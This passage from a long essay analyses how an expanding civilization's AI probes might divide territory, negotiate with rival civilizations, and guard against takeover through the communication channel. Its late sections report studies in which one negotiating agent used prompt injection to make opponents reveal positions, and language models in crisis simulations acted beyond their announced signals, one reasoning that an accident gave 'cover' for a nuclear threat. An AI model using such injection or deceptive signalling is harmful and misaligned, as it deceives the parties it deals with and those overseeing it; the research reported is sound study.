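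The harder quantity to estimate is *a*. Riché's *The Convergent Path to the Stars* starts from the principle that we should assume two civilizations produce similar value if we have nothing to tell them apart. We are so bad at predicting what a civilization will do with the far future that humanity would have to look very abnormal to justify another assumption. Wiblin makes the same comparison, saying that it is good for us to hold a galaxy only if we are better than the "random background replacement civilisation" that would otherwise come along.

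Finnveden gives one reason to rate other civilizations lower. If there are no moral truths for civilizations to converge on, a person's values are more likely to match those of other humans than those of aliens. Rivals are also a selected group. Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that a strong central government would be tempted to ban distant colonies because it could not control them, and that the ban would fail if a single group got through. So a rival may descend from a faction its own government tried to stop. But the home civilization has been through the same selection, which is some reason to expect the two to be alike.

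Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, notes that if other civilizations share our values, space may be well used even if nobody from Earth settles it. But its toy model shows how the prospect of war can distort planning. Expanding civilizations in the model either keep to their own volumes or fight until one takes everything it could ever have reached. War wastes so much that someone who wants the largest total value, and thinks war likely enough, should plan as if there were no rivals. That may be a reasonable way to choose research priorities, but a probe's contact instructions matter only if there is a rival.

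Fighting over a system makes little sense if the rival would use it nearly as well as the home civilization would. Suppose the home civilization cares only about how well the system is used, not who uses it. Suppose also that it has an even chance of winning and expects a war to destroy a fifth of the system's value. Fighting is then better than handing the system over only if the rival's use would be worth less than two thirds as much as the home civilization's. If the chance of winning is one in ten, the threshold falls to about 29%. This is a good argument for modest demands and for dividing systems when it is unclear who came first, but a poor one for always giving way, because a rival that expected this could take the whole border one galaxy at a time.

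### A worthless or cruel project

Dislike of the rival's project makes peace harder to reach. Suppose a war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, and each side thinks a galaxy in the other's hands is worth a times one in its own. The range of divisions that both prefer to war then has width

d(1 + a)/(1 − a).

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize and each side thinks the other's use of it is worthless, the range of divisions both prefer to war covers a fifth of the prize, as in Powell's version of the problem. If each thinks the other's use is half as good as its own, the range triples to 60%. If each thinks the other's use is half as bad as its own is good, the range shrinks to less than 7%. It disappears when each thinks the other's use is as bad as its own is good (a = −1), because each then counts the other's loss as an equal gain, and destroying both sides' galaxies leaves neither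 worse off by its own standards.

A merely worthless project, such as turning galaxies into paperclips, therefore gives no more reason to fight than ordinary competition does. A cruel project gives more reason, because the home civilization might then think it better to wreck the rival's galaxies than to leave them alone. It probably could not conquer them across a void, but it might be able to destroy some of them. The rival might think the same about the home civilization. Either could be mistaken, and neither could easily undo the damage.

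Besides dividing territory, the two sides can negotiate over how each uses its share. Finnveden imagines a civilization that experiments on minds without regard for their suffering, and suggests compensating it for using something like anaesthesia. Suppose this would reduce the output of each of the rival's galaxies by 2%. The home civilization could make up the loss across 50 galaxies by ceding the rival one more. If the home civilization had considered each of those 50 as bad as one of its own is good, it would end up far better off. Wiblin thinks that a civilization which objects to a rival's practices could probably stop them with far fewer resources through trade than through war.

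Checking that the rival keeps such a bargain would be as hard as checking any other commitment. Payment also gives rivals a motive to start cruel practices, or pretend to, so that someone will pay them to stop. A probe could limit payment to practices that began before the rival could have known about the home civilization.

### When the rival is an AI

An AI may value resources in proportion to their amount, so that two galaxies are twice as good as one. Bostrom calls such goals resource-hungry, and contrasts them with resource-satiable goals, which a modest amount of resources can largely fulfil. He thinks human values are quite satiable, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

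Resource-hungry rivals insist on a larger share. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. A rival whose satisfaction grows in proportion to its resources expects 0.4 of the prize from fighting and won't accept less. If its satisfaction grew with the square root of its resources, it would accept 0.2. The hungry rival is easier to deal with in other ways. It will give up nearly anything for enough material, which makes it a good candidate for Finnveden's payment. It is also indifferent between an equal division and a fair lottery for the whole, while a satiable rival would much prefer the division. A satiable rival that already has enough may still be aggressive if it wants buffer zones to protect what it has.

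An AI's past behaviour may predict its future behaviour better than a people's would, though its commitments would be no easier to check.

Some AI rivals may have outlived their makers, who might have died out, handed over power willingly, or lost it by force. A probe could seldom tell which from outside. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that two beings with the same abilities and the same experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. By that principle, the AI's origin does not make its interests count for less. Its origin also seems a weak reason to deny its claim to galaxies that were empty when it settled them. If it wronged its makers, it owes them redress, but the home civilization gains no title to its stars. Any makers who survive may deserve help.

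The survival of an AI's creators is weak evidence of how well the AI uses space. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an AI that takes power from humanity but conserves our species, as we have conserved giant pandas. Forethought still counts this as an existential catastrophe if the future the AI creates has almost no value.

A home civilization might order its probes to fight any AI that had overthrown its makers, hoping to discourage such takeovers. But few AIs would learn of the order in time for it to affect them, and it would start wars with rivals that might otherwise have been peaceful. The policy could also backfire, because the home civilization's own probes are AIs whose builders may be hundreds of millions of light years away. They would look to a rival like machines that had outlived their makers.

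Bostrom and Carl Shulman address the related question of how people should live with AIs that have moral status and political rights. On his website, Bostrom summarizes their answer as the need for a "modus vivendi", an arrangement that lets parties coexist without agreeing on everything. A border that both sides respect would be an example.

### Norms that older powers may share

Others besides the home civilization and the rival may have a stake in how the two treat each other. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be galaxy-sized civilizations, superintelligent AIs, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in. He thinks such a host probably exists, because it could exist in several ways. An infinite universe, for example, would almost certainly contain very advanced civilizations.

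The host might care about places it can't reach. It could still influence them by predicting how the actors there will behave and treating things those actors care about accordingly. Its members may also share norms, either because advanced civilizations come to want similar things or because each adjusts its behavior to what it expects of the others.

A newcomer would then have a practical reason to respect those norms. Bostrom adds moral reasons. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. Members of the host may also know more about ethics than we do, since they know more about nearly everything else. He says a newcomer should not insist on the way of weighing interests it finds fairest, because the host might weigh them by person, by civilization or by unit of energy, or give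 older civilizations more weight. This suggests that a probe should treat its designers' idea of a fair division as an opening proposal.

The main objection is that nobody knows what the host's norms are. Bostrom concedes this, and also that the host's members might be in conflict with one another. If the norms reflect power, they could permit conquest, so appealing to the host isn't enough to decide whether a probe should halt or seize territory. Bostrom also suggests that the host may scrutinise how a civilization reached its decision, and that "game theory may be morally suspect".

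He expects a superintelligence to be better than we are at working out the norms, and suggests that until we know more, we keep open the option of using resources as the host would wish. The most useful advice here for a probe is to prefer actions it can undo. It can advance again after halting, but it can't restore a galaxy's inhabitants after killing them. This advice makes sense even if there is no host, and it doesn't require deferring to a rival just because the rival is older.

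### Rivals who reason alike

In a 2017 paper on cooperation across a very large universe, Caspar Oesterheld argued for cooperating even with agents one can't influence. He built on Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. If two players reason the same way about a Prisoner's Dilemma, they will make the same choice, so each should choose as if choosing for both. A large universe would contain many agents who reason alike but value different things. By taking one another's values into account, even without contact, they could all do better by their own standards.

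This argument could apply to two default policies written in ignorance of each other. Suppose there is a chance r that the rival's designers reason as the home civilization's did and so make the same choice. Otherwise, the rival cooperates half the time, whatever the home civilization does. With the earlier payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one defects), cooperating does better on average if r is above 3/7, or about 43%, which is a lot of confidence to have about strangers. If each defection also does 10 points of irreversible damage to the other side, r only has to exceed 1/9, or about 11%. The required r falls as conflict becomes more destructive.

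A designer who counts only the effects an action causes will reject this calculation, because it treats one's own choice as evidence about the rival's. Even a designer who accepts it must show that the two sides are alike in how they make this choice, and similar knowledge of physics or a similar evolutionary history may not be enough. Finnveden argues that our own existence is evidence that life elsewhere arises roughly as it did here. He also says that our many wars are some evidence that other intelligent species fight wars too. So a rival may resemble us without being cooperative.

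### What a probe could observe

A rival's past behaviour is better evidence of its aims than its messages, especially behaviour from before it knew the home civilization might be watching. In the example with homes a billion light years apart and fronts moving at half the speed of light, the fronts first meet a billion years after both set out. An observer at the border then sees rival galaxies more than 250 million light years beyond it as they were before anyone there could have seen the home civilization. The rival could still have staged its good behaviour for any possible observer, but only by keeping it up across whole galaxies for millions of years. The telescope array that Millidge describes could in principle make out features about 100 kilometres across at that distance, enough to tell whether a planet is still whole.

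| What the probe sees | What it should do | How the sign could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The rival left living planets alone | Settle for a smaller share where a system is in dispute | The rival may be saving them for later |
| Many stars behind the front are unused | Offer a division rather than a lottery | The rival may have hidden weapons or factories there |
| The rival uses every star, in the same way | Offer material in exchange for concessions, and expect the rival to take whatever the probe leaves empty | Thorough use need not mean hostility |
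| Habitats seem to contain minds | Avoid attacking them, even in a war | The rival may have built decoys |
| The rival makes many minds suffer | Offer payment to stop it, and cede no more space without such terms | The probe may misread alien minds, or the rival may be seeking payment |
| The rival stops where a third civilization has settled | Rely more on the convention of first settlement | The rival may only fear that neighbour |

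A probe should need stronger evidence to become harsher than to become more generous. If it misjudges the rival's character and accepts too small a share, the home civilization loses some galaxies, which the rival may still use well. If it mistakes a strange but harmless project for cruelty and attacks, it may kill minds it can't bring back and start a war along the rest of the border. Generosity also needs a limit, so that a rival can't keep winning concessions by displaying good behaviour. The probe could be more flexible about disputed systems while still defending the ones it clearly settled first.

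## Whether the probe may negotiate

By watching a rival for millions of years, a probe can learn how the rival treats living planets and unused stars, but not what it would accept for a disputed galaxy or whether its last raid was a mistake. The probe might find out by asking. Before launch, the home civilization has to decide whether the probe may ask, what it may reveal in return, and whether anything it agrees to will be binding.

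### A scale of mandates

A probe's mandate can range from no contact to control over war and peace. Each level after silence in the table includes the powers of the levels above it and adds new ones.

| Mandate | What the probe may do | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Watch and listen | Correct a mistake the rival makes about it |
| Identification only | Announce its presence, its landing date and the border rule it follows | Answer questions |
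| Exchange of information | Ask and answer questions, compare records, explain an accident | Promise anything |
| Provisional agreement | Settle terms that last only if someone else confirms them | Guarantee the terms |
| Binding local agreement | Make promises about the systems it holds, which other probes must respect | Bargain for its neighbours, or start a war |
| Authority over force | Decide when to threaten, attack or stop fighting | Bind regions beyond its reach |

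A silent probe may still defend itself if its default policy is to hold and defend. At the last level, the probe can depart from the fixed rule and use its own judgement about force.

Diplomats distinguish between provisional and binding agreements. An envoy with full powers carries a document authorising her to commit her government, but an envoy who signs subject to confirmation commits nobody until her government agrees. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers both cases. Under it, a state that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose.

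Even on Earth, waiting for confirmation could be deadly. British and American envoys signed the Treaty of Ghent on 24 December 1814, but its terms ended the fighting only once both governments had ratified it. Two weeks later, before the news had crossed the Atlantic, hundreds of soldiers died in the Battle of New Orleans. An envoy may also understand the situation better than the government instructing him. In 1847 President Polk recalled his negotiator in Mexico, Nicholas Trist, who stayed anyway and signed a peace treaty. Polk was furious, but he sent the treaty to the Senate, which approved it.

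At the border in the earlier example, confirmation from home would take a billion years, so a group of neighbouring probes would make a better approver. If they were ten light years away, they could reply within 20 years, and they could check the terms against their own observations without reading any of the rival's messages. Meanwhile, both sides would leave the disputed sites as they were, much as states do between signing and ratifying a treaty. But the approvers would depend partly on the envoy's report, and a rival that had corrupted the envoy could use the report to influence them. A short report in a fixed format would make that harder.

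### What talks could gain

Talks could settle who came first. In the earlier Hawk-Dove example, if comparing landing records cut the rate at which each side misjudges the holder from 20% to 5%, each side's average payoff would rise from 12 to about 17.6, a gain of 14% of the system's value. The gain is smaller if the rival forges its records, but forged records have to match what both sides can see, such as the size of the rival's factories.

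Talks could also reveal the bargaining range, but only partly, because of Fearon's objection that a rival has a reason to exaggerate what it would fight for. Evidence that the other side can check works better. In the earlier case of a defender with hidden forces, the defender would concede at most half of the prize. The rival will accept half once its estimate of its own chance of winning falls from 90% to 60%. The defender therefore has to reveal only enough of its hidden strength to lower the estimate to 60%, and can keep the rest secret.

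A probe that can talk can explain a mistake, but the explanation alone means little, because a deliberate attacker would offer the same one. Compensation makes it believable. In the repeated game used earlier, a side that defects once and then gives its victim the 3 points the victim lost ends up with 2 points, less than the 3 it would have had by cooperating. A side would do this only if it had defected by mistake or expected to gain from the resulting trust. A probe that may only exchange information can't offer compensation, so this remedy requires at least a provisional mandate.

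Finally, the two sides may want different things. Suppose one values a system's starlight at 80 and its planets and asteroids at 20, while the other values the starlight at 20 and the planets and asteroids at 80. Splitting everything equally gives each side 50. If each side takes all of what it values more, each gets 80. No border rule that strangers could guess would produce this division, because each side has to learn what the other wants.

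### What could go wrong through the channel

A rival could use the channel to take over the probe, either by exploiting a fault in the program that reads its messages or by persuading the AI with arguments. The danger grows as the conversation becomes less restricted. If the probe accepts only messages from a menu of 16, its designers can test its response to every one. Ten such messages make about a trillion possible sequences, which an advanced civilization might still be able to check before launch. A single free message of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible forms, and nobody could check them all. Restricting messages to a menu makes manipulation harder, but the probe may then fail to discover, for example, that the rival wants asteroids rather than starlight.

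The channel could also leak secrets. The location of home is less sensitive for an expanding civilization than for one that sends out a few scouts, because a rival that can see the settled galaxies can estimate their centre. Other secrets matter more. If two equally strong sides each expect 0.4 of a prize from war, they might agree on an equal split. A rival that learned the probe would accept 0.4 could offer just over that and keep nearly everything the two sides save by not fighting. Worse, habitats that survive lasers by changing course at random are safe only while the rival can't predict the changes, so a negotiator that knew how those courses are chosen could give away the whole defence. The designers can prevent this by keeping such knowledge out of the negotiator.

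The probe may be faulty. If probes settle a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in hops of ten light years, the last of them are 10,000 generations removed from the first. If one copy in a million contains an error that changes its mandate, and all its descendants inherit the error, about 1% of the probes on the far side would have an altered mandate. Checking each copy against a master record would prevent most of these errors, but it would not catch a mandate that the designers wrote badly.

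A rival also needs to know that others will honour the probe's promises. Neighbouring probes might ignore them, or a later message from home might cancel them. The home civilization can reduce this problem by instructing every probe before launch to respect any agreement within the mandate, and by giving each one a cryptographic signature that others can verify. The rival can't confirm that these instructions exist, but if it is willing to start with a small agreement and wait, it can observe whether neighbouring probes respect the terms.

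### An agent who cannot concede

Authority to make concessions can weaken a negotiator. Schelling observed that a government free to negotiate the best terms it can get may give way, because its partners know it would rather concede than break off talks. If its legislature has fixed the limits by law, its partners know it can't concede beyond them. He added that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist, because the company has to think about its reputation in later cases.

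The same applies to a probe. If each side again expects 0.4 of a prize from war, a probe free to accept 0.41 might end up with 0.41. A probe forbidden to accept less than 0.5 gets 0.5 from a rival that is free to agree. If the rival's probe has the same limit, only an equal split is possible. If both home civilizations raised the limit to 0.55, no agreement would be possible and the two sides would be back in a commitment race.

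As with the house buyer's bet, a limit helps only if the rival knows about it. Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally can't escape an agreement by showing that its envoy exceeded a limit on their authority, unless it had told the other states about that limit beforehand. A probe could likewise announce at the start of talks what it has no power to concede. This would reveal the limit in its mandate, which might be 0.5, but not the 0.4 it expects from war. The announcement is harmless if the home civilization would be content with a settlement at that limit.

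However, a probe that can't concede can't use what it learns, for example that the rival landed first. It also couldn't accept the fallbacks described earlier, such as a lottery in place of a war, unless its designers had written an exception. A reasonable compromise is to let the probe change its view of the facts but not its definition of a fair share.

### When talking is worth the risk

Whether to allow talks depends on whether they would prevent more expected loss from war than they would risk through the communication channel. Suppose that without talks there is a 5% chance of a war in which the home civilization would lose 20% of its holdings, and that talks would cut the chance to 1%. The expected loss from war falls from 1% of holdings to 0.2%, a reduction of 0.8%. If the rival could use the channel to take everything, talks are worthwhile only if the chance of that is below about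 0.8%.

More generally, let p₀ and p₁ be the chances of war without and with talks, and L the share of holdings that a war would cost. The highest acceptable chance of losing everything through the channel is

t = (p₀ − p₁)L / (1 − p₁L).

The denominator is there because a takeover can seize only what a war would have left. The denominator makes little difference when wars are rare. The other rows in the table are guesses, chosen to show how much the answer depends on where the two sides meet.

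| Situation | War without talks | War with talks | Share of holdings a war would cost | Highest acceptable chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5% | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Both sides have machines in one system | 50% | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| Neighbouring galaxies, with a void between them | 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.01% |

Talks are therefore most valuable where distance protects neither side. A probe has much less to gain by opening the rival's messages when a void separates the two sides and their dispersed settlements are hard to destroy.

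In these figures, "everything" means whatever the rival could reach through the channel. Suppose a war would be confined to one galaxy, but a corrupted probe could corrupt all 4,000 probes in the part of the border where no probe can have heard of another's contact before making its own. Then the loss is 4,000 times larger, and if takeovers are independent, the acceptable chance for each probe falls from 0.8% to about two in a million. Limiting the negotiating probe to short, fixed reports to the others does more to make talks worthwhile than any improvement in its diplomacy.

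Even when talks pass this test, the probe should get each additional power only if the benefit outweighs the added risk. Suppose that with a mandate to make binding agreements, the chance of war is 1% and the chance of a takeover is 0.5%. The expected loss is 0.7% of holdings, less than the 1% expected from silence. If a mandate only to exchange information leaves a 2% chance of war but a 0.2% chance of a takeover, the expected loss is 0.6%, so the narrower mandate is better.

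Authority to start or stop fighting is the hardest power to justify. If a probe may start a war on its own judgement, a rival or a copying error could turn it against neighbours who had done nothing. Authority to stop fighting seems safer, and a ceasefire is impossible without it. But a manipulative rival would most like to exploit this power, since the rival could talk the probe into lowering its defences and then attack. The designers could limit this risk by letting the probe agree only to short ceasefires at its own sites and renew them if the rival complies.

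### Why many probes need one mandate

If mandates differ from probe to probe, a rival can look for the most generous one. Suppose ten probes each have a minimum acceptable share of a disputed site, drawn uniformly at random between 0.4 and 0.6. The average minimum would be 0.5, but the most lenient probe would accept about 0.42, and the rival could choose to deal with that one. A rival could also exploit rare faults. If 1% of probes, scattered at random, have a faulty mandate, a rival that approaches 300 probes has a 95% chance of meeting at least one faulty one.

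Distance limits this search along the border as a whole, because the rival's probes can't exchange information in time either. Within a single galaxy, which a signal can cross in 100,000 years, a patient rival could sound out every probe within reach.

Separate deals can also contradict one another. One probe might let the rival's craft pass through a region that another probe has orders to defend. The second probe would fire on them, and the rival would see a broken promise. Two probes might also trade away the same unoccupied star to different factions of the rival. Letting each probe bargain only over what it holds itself prevents most of these clashes. Probes with claims in the same system would need to choose one spokesman or require all of them to consent to any agreement.

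In Scientific American's *How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe*, the astronomer Avi Loeb warns humanity against sending mixed messages to an alien probe, because we could no longer tell which message it was responding to. He wants one international body to coordinate the policy and all governments to police it. A home civilization would have the same problem if its probes tried different approaches on the same rival.

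Identical probes would share any flaw. The designers can give all probes the same negotiating limits but build the programs that read messages in several different ways. A flaw in one program would then not affect every probe, and the rival would still find no probe more generous than the rest.

### Existing rules for contact

People have already written rules for answering aliens, though for a different situation. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics first adopted principles for scientists who detect a signal, and in 1995 its committee drafted a supplement on replies, according to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025). SETI stands for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The current version of the principles, the academy's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 June 2026 and replaced a 2010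 version.

Under its seventh principle, researchers should cooperate with international consultations, held through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, on whether to reply to a confirmed detection and what to say. Nobody should reply until those consultations finish. The Academy leaves the procedure to a separate agreement. The Academy also counts an alien artefact as evidence of technology, so in principle the rule covers a probe as well as a radio signal. On the scale above, this means silence until a distant authority confirms something more.

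Humanity has not kept to one mandate. The Academy's principles guide researchers in the search but do not cover messages that people send before anyone has detected a signal. Bilder, an international lawyer, counts at least twelve such messages in the 2020 comment *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)* and considers whether a UN treaty should govern contact. Critics fear that these messages reveal our existence to someone dangerous. This argument is weaker for an expanding civilization, because the galaxies it has altered reveal its existence anyway.

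The futurist Allen Tough thought the older versions of these rules were poorly suited to a nearby probe. In 1995 the drafters wanted a UN committee and then the General Assembly to consider any reply. Tough pointed out in *Small Smart Interstellar Probes* that a probe that had started a conversation might take weeks of silence as unfriendly or even hostile. Checking that the probe was genuine might also require talking to it. His own 1997 draft has the researcher who receives the message handle the technical arrangements, a team of experts confirm where the message came from, and a committee of at most 20 people oversee a public dialogue. By June 1998 he doubted that detailed procedures were useful, because a probe that had reached us would probably come from a civilization thousands of years ahead of ours and might control the conversation itself.

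Loeb (2021), in *Protocol for Contact with Extraterrestrial Equipment*, likewise notes that there is no international agreement on how to deal with a visiting object, and says the UN should write one. He recommends first observing the object passively. Since nobody can predict its behaviour, he expects people to have to make later decisions in real time, which in effect gives wide discretion to whoever is in charge then.

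Tough wanted humans to be truthful with the visitor and to presume that it was friendly. Watson (2026), in the blog post *On Protocols for Activities Following Discovery of an ETI Probe*, calls this well-intentioned but wrongheaded, because a mistake could end the human race. He accepts lies if they reduce that risk, and advises people to assume that the probe is intelligent even if it seems not to be, since an intelligent machine can easily pretend otherwise. His most useful proposal is a test for any protocol: it should still lead to the same action however many times each side adjusts for the other's expectations. Watson allows that honesty might pass this test. A home civilization that lets its probes lie would find it harder to convince others of the probes' landing dates and announced limits.

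These proposals tell people on a planet how to receive a visitor, but at a border both parties are visitors. The proposals are more useful as evidence of how a rival might behave. If its designers adopted something like the Academy's principle, its probes would not answer a greeting until they had permission from home. A probe should therefore not treat silence as a hostile act. If both sides' probes followed that rule, neither would ever speak, and the two sides would have to rely entirely on border rules that don't require talks.

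In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) describe an "Ambassador" probe that humanity could send to meet other civilizations. They build on Ronald Bracewell's 1960 idea of cheap intelligent probes that wait near stars for someone to talk to. The probe must not harm the civilization it meets or endanger humanity, for example by revealing Earth's location. It might also hide the path by which it arrived. Hein and Baxter suggest that people publicly debate and agree, before launch, on how to balance the opportunities of contact against the risks of exposure, and that this policy guide the AI.

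Hein and Baxter don't say whether the Ambassador could make promises or use force, so it fits best at the level of exchanging information. Bracewell suggested that a probe speak through one competent worldwide body, such as NASA, to avoid setting groups against each other. A probe facing a rival divided into factions would have the same difficulty, without knowing which faction, if any, could speak for the others. Hein and Baxter also describe transmitting an updated AI to a probe at the speed of light. The home civilization could then replace an outdated negotiator without launching another craft, but the probe would have to accept a new mind by radio, and a rival would have a strong reason to forge that transmission.

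### Experiments with AI negotiators

Nobody has tested an AI in a negotiation like this one, but researchers have begun to test how current AI systems bargain and handle crises. In the largest bargaining study, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people from more than 50 countries each write instructions for a negotiating agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. Every agent then negotiated against every other, for about 120,000 negotiations in total. One scenario was the sale of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The others, about a tenancy and a job offer, covered several issues and left room for trades that helped both sides.

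Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often and so did better overall in the tenancy and job scenarios. They got less from the deals they did make. Dominant agents got more from their deals, but the two sides together created somewhat less total value. This fits the earlier argument that firmness brings better terms at some risk of no agreement, although the study found no clear effect of dominance on how often agents reached a deal.

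The most important result for a probe is that one agent can manipulate another through the messages they exchange. The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection. It hid commands in its messages, and its opponents obeyed them and revealed their bargaining positions. Its opponents also rated it among the worst to deal with, in the bottom 4%. The agent with the best combined score planned its strategy in detail beforehand, had safeguards against revealing the plan, and reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations.

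Every agent in the competition ran on the same model, as identical probes would, which may have helped one trick work on so many of them. GPT-4o-mini is old and weak by current standards, so its gullibility is poor evidence of how easily a mature civilization's AI could be tricked. But the rival would be just as advanced, and the experiment didn't test a very capable attacker against a very capable defender. It also involved no threat of war, and each pair met only briefly and already shared a language.

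Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested something closer to a confrontation. Three more capable models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

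The models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of cases when the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of cases once it reached the middle and upper levels of escalation. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

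No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest option any of them chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of moves. Schelling's agent who can't concede does well against someone who can, but here neither side would concede. All 21 games had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But the games rewarded winning and gave the two sides no way to sign an agreement, so the result doesn't show that the same models would refuse a good compromise in real talks.

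Payne also built in accidents, which sometimes replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one. They occurred in 86% of games. Opponents were not told and could not distinguish accidents from deliberate moves, which the models sometimes exploited. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat. This supports the earlier point that an explanation needs compensation to be believable, because the side that had the accident could also benefit from the misunderstanding.

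The change in GPT-5.2 is more worrying for anyone who has to certify a negotiator before launch. In games against other models without a deadline, it was consistently restrained and won none. With a deadline, it won 75%, and its median peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Payne warns that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects. The experiment is small, and the makers of all three models have since released newer ones.

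Each model also played a copy of itself, which bears on how a policy would do against a rival that had written the same one. Claude's game reached nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2's game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. But each model played itself only once, and the scenarios differed, so these games can't show which model is safer with its copy.

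Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions and that his scenarios are artificial. A probe at a border would face a rival with no shared history, over far longer periods, and with weapons and defences that the models never had to consider. Its designers can't use the experiments to estimate how likely talks are to prevent a war, which helps to set the threshold, or how likely a takeover is, which they would have to compare with that threshold. The experiments do give them a reason to test a negotiator both with and without a deadline. Two fronts closing on the same galaxy create a deadline, and an AI that was patient in every rehearsal without one might behave differently.
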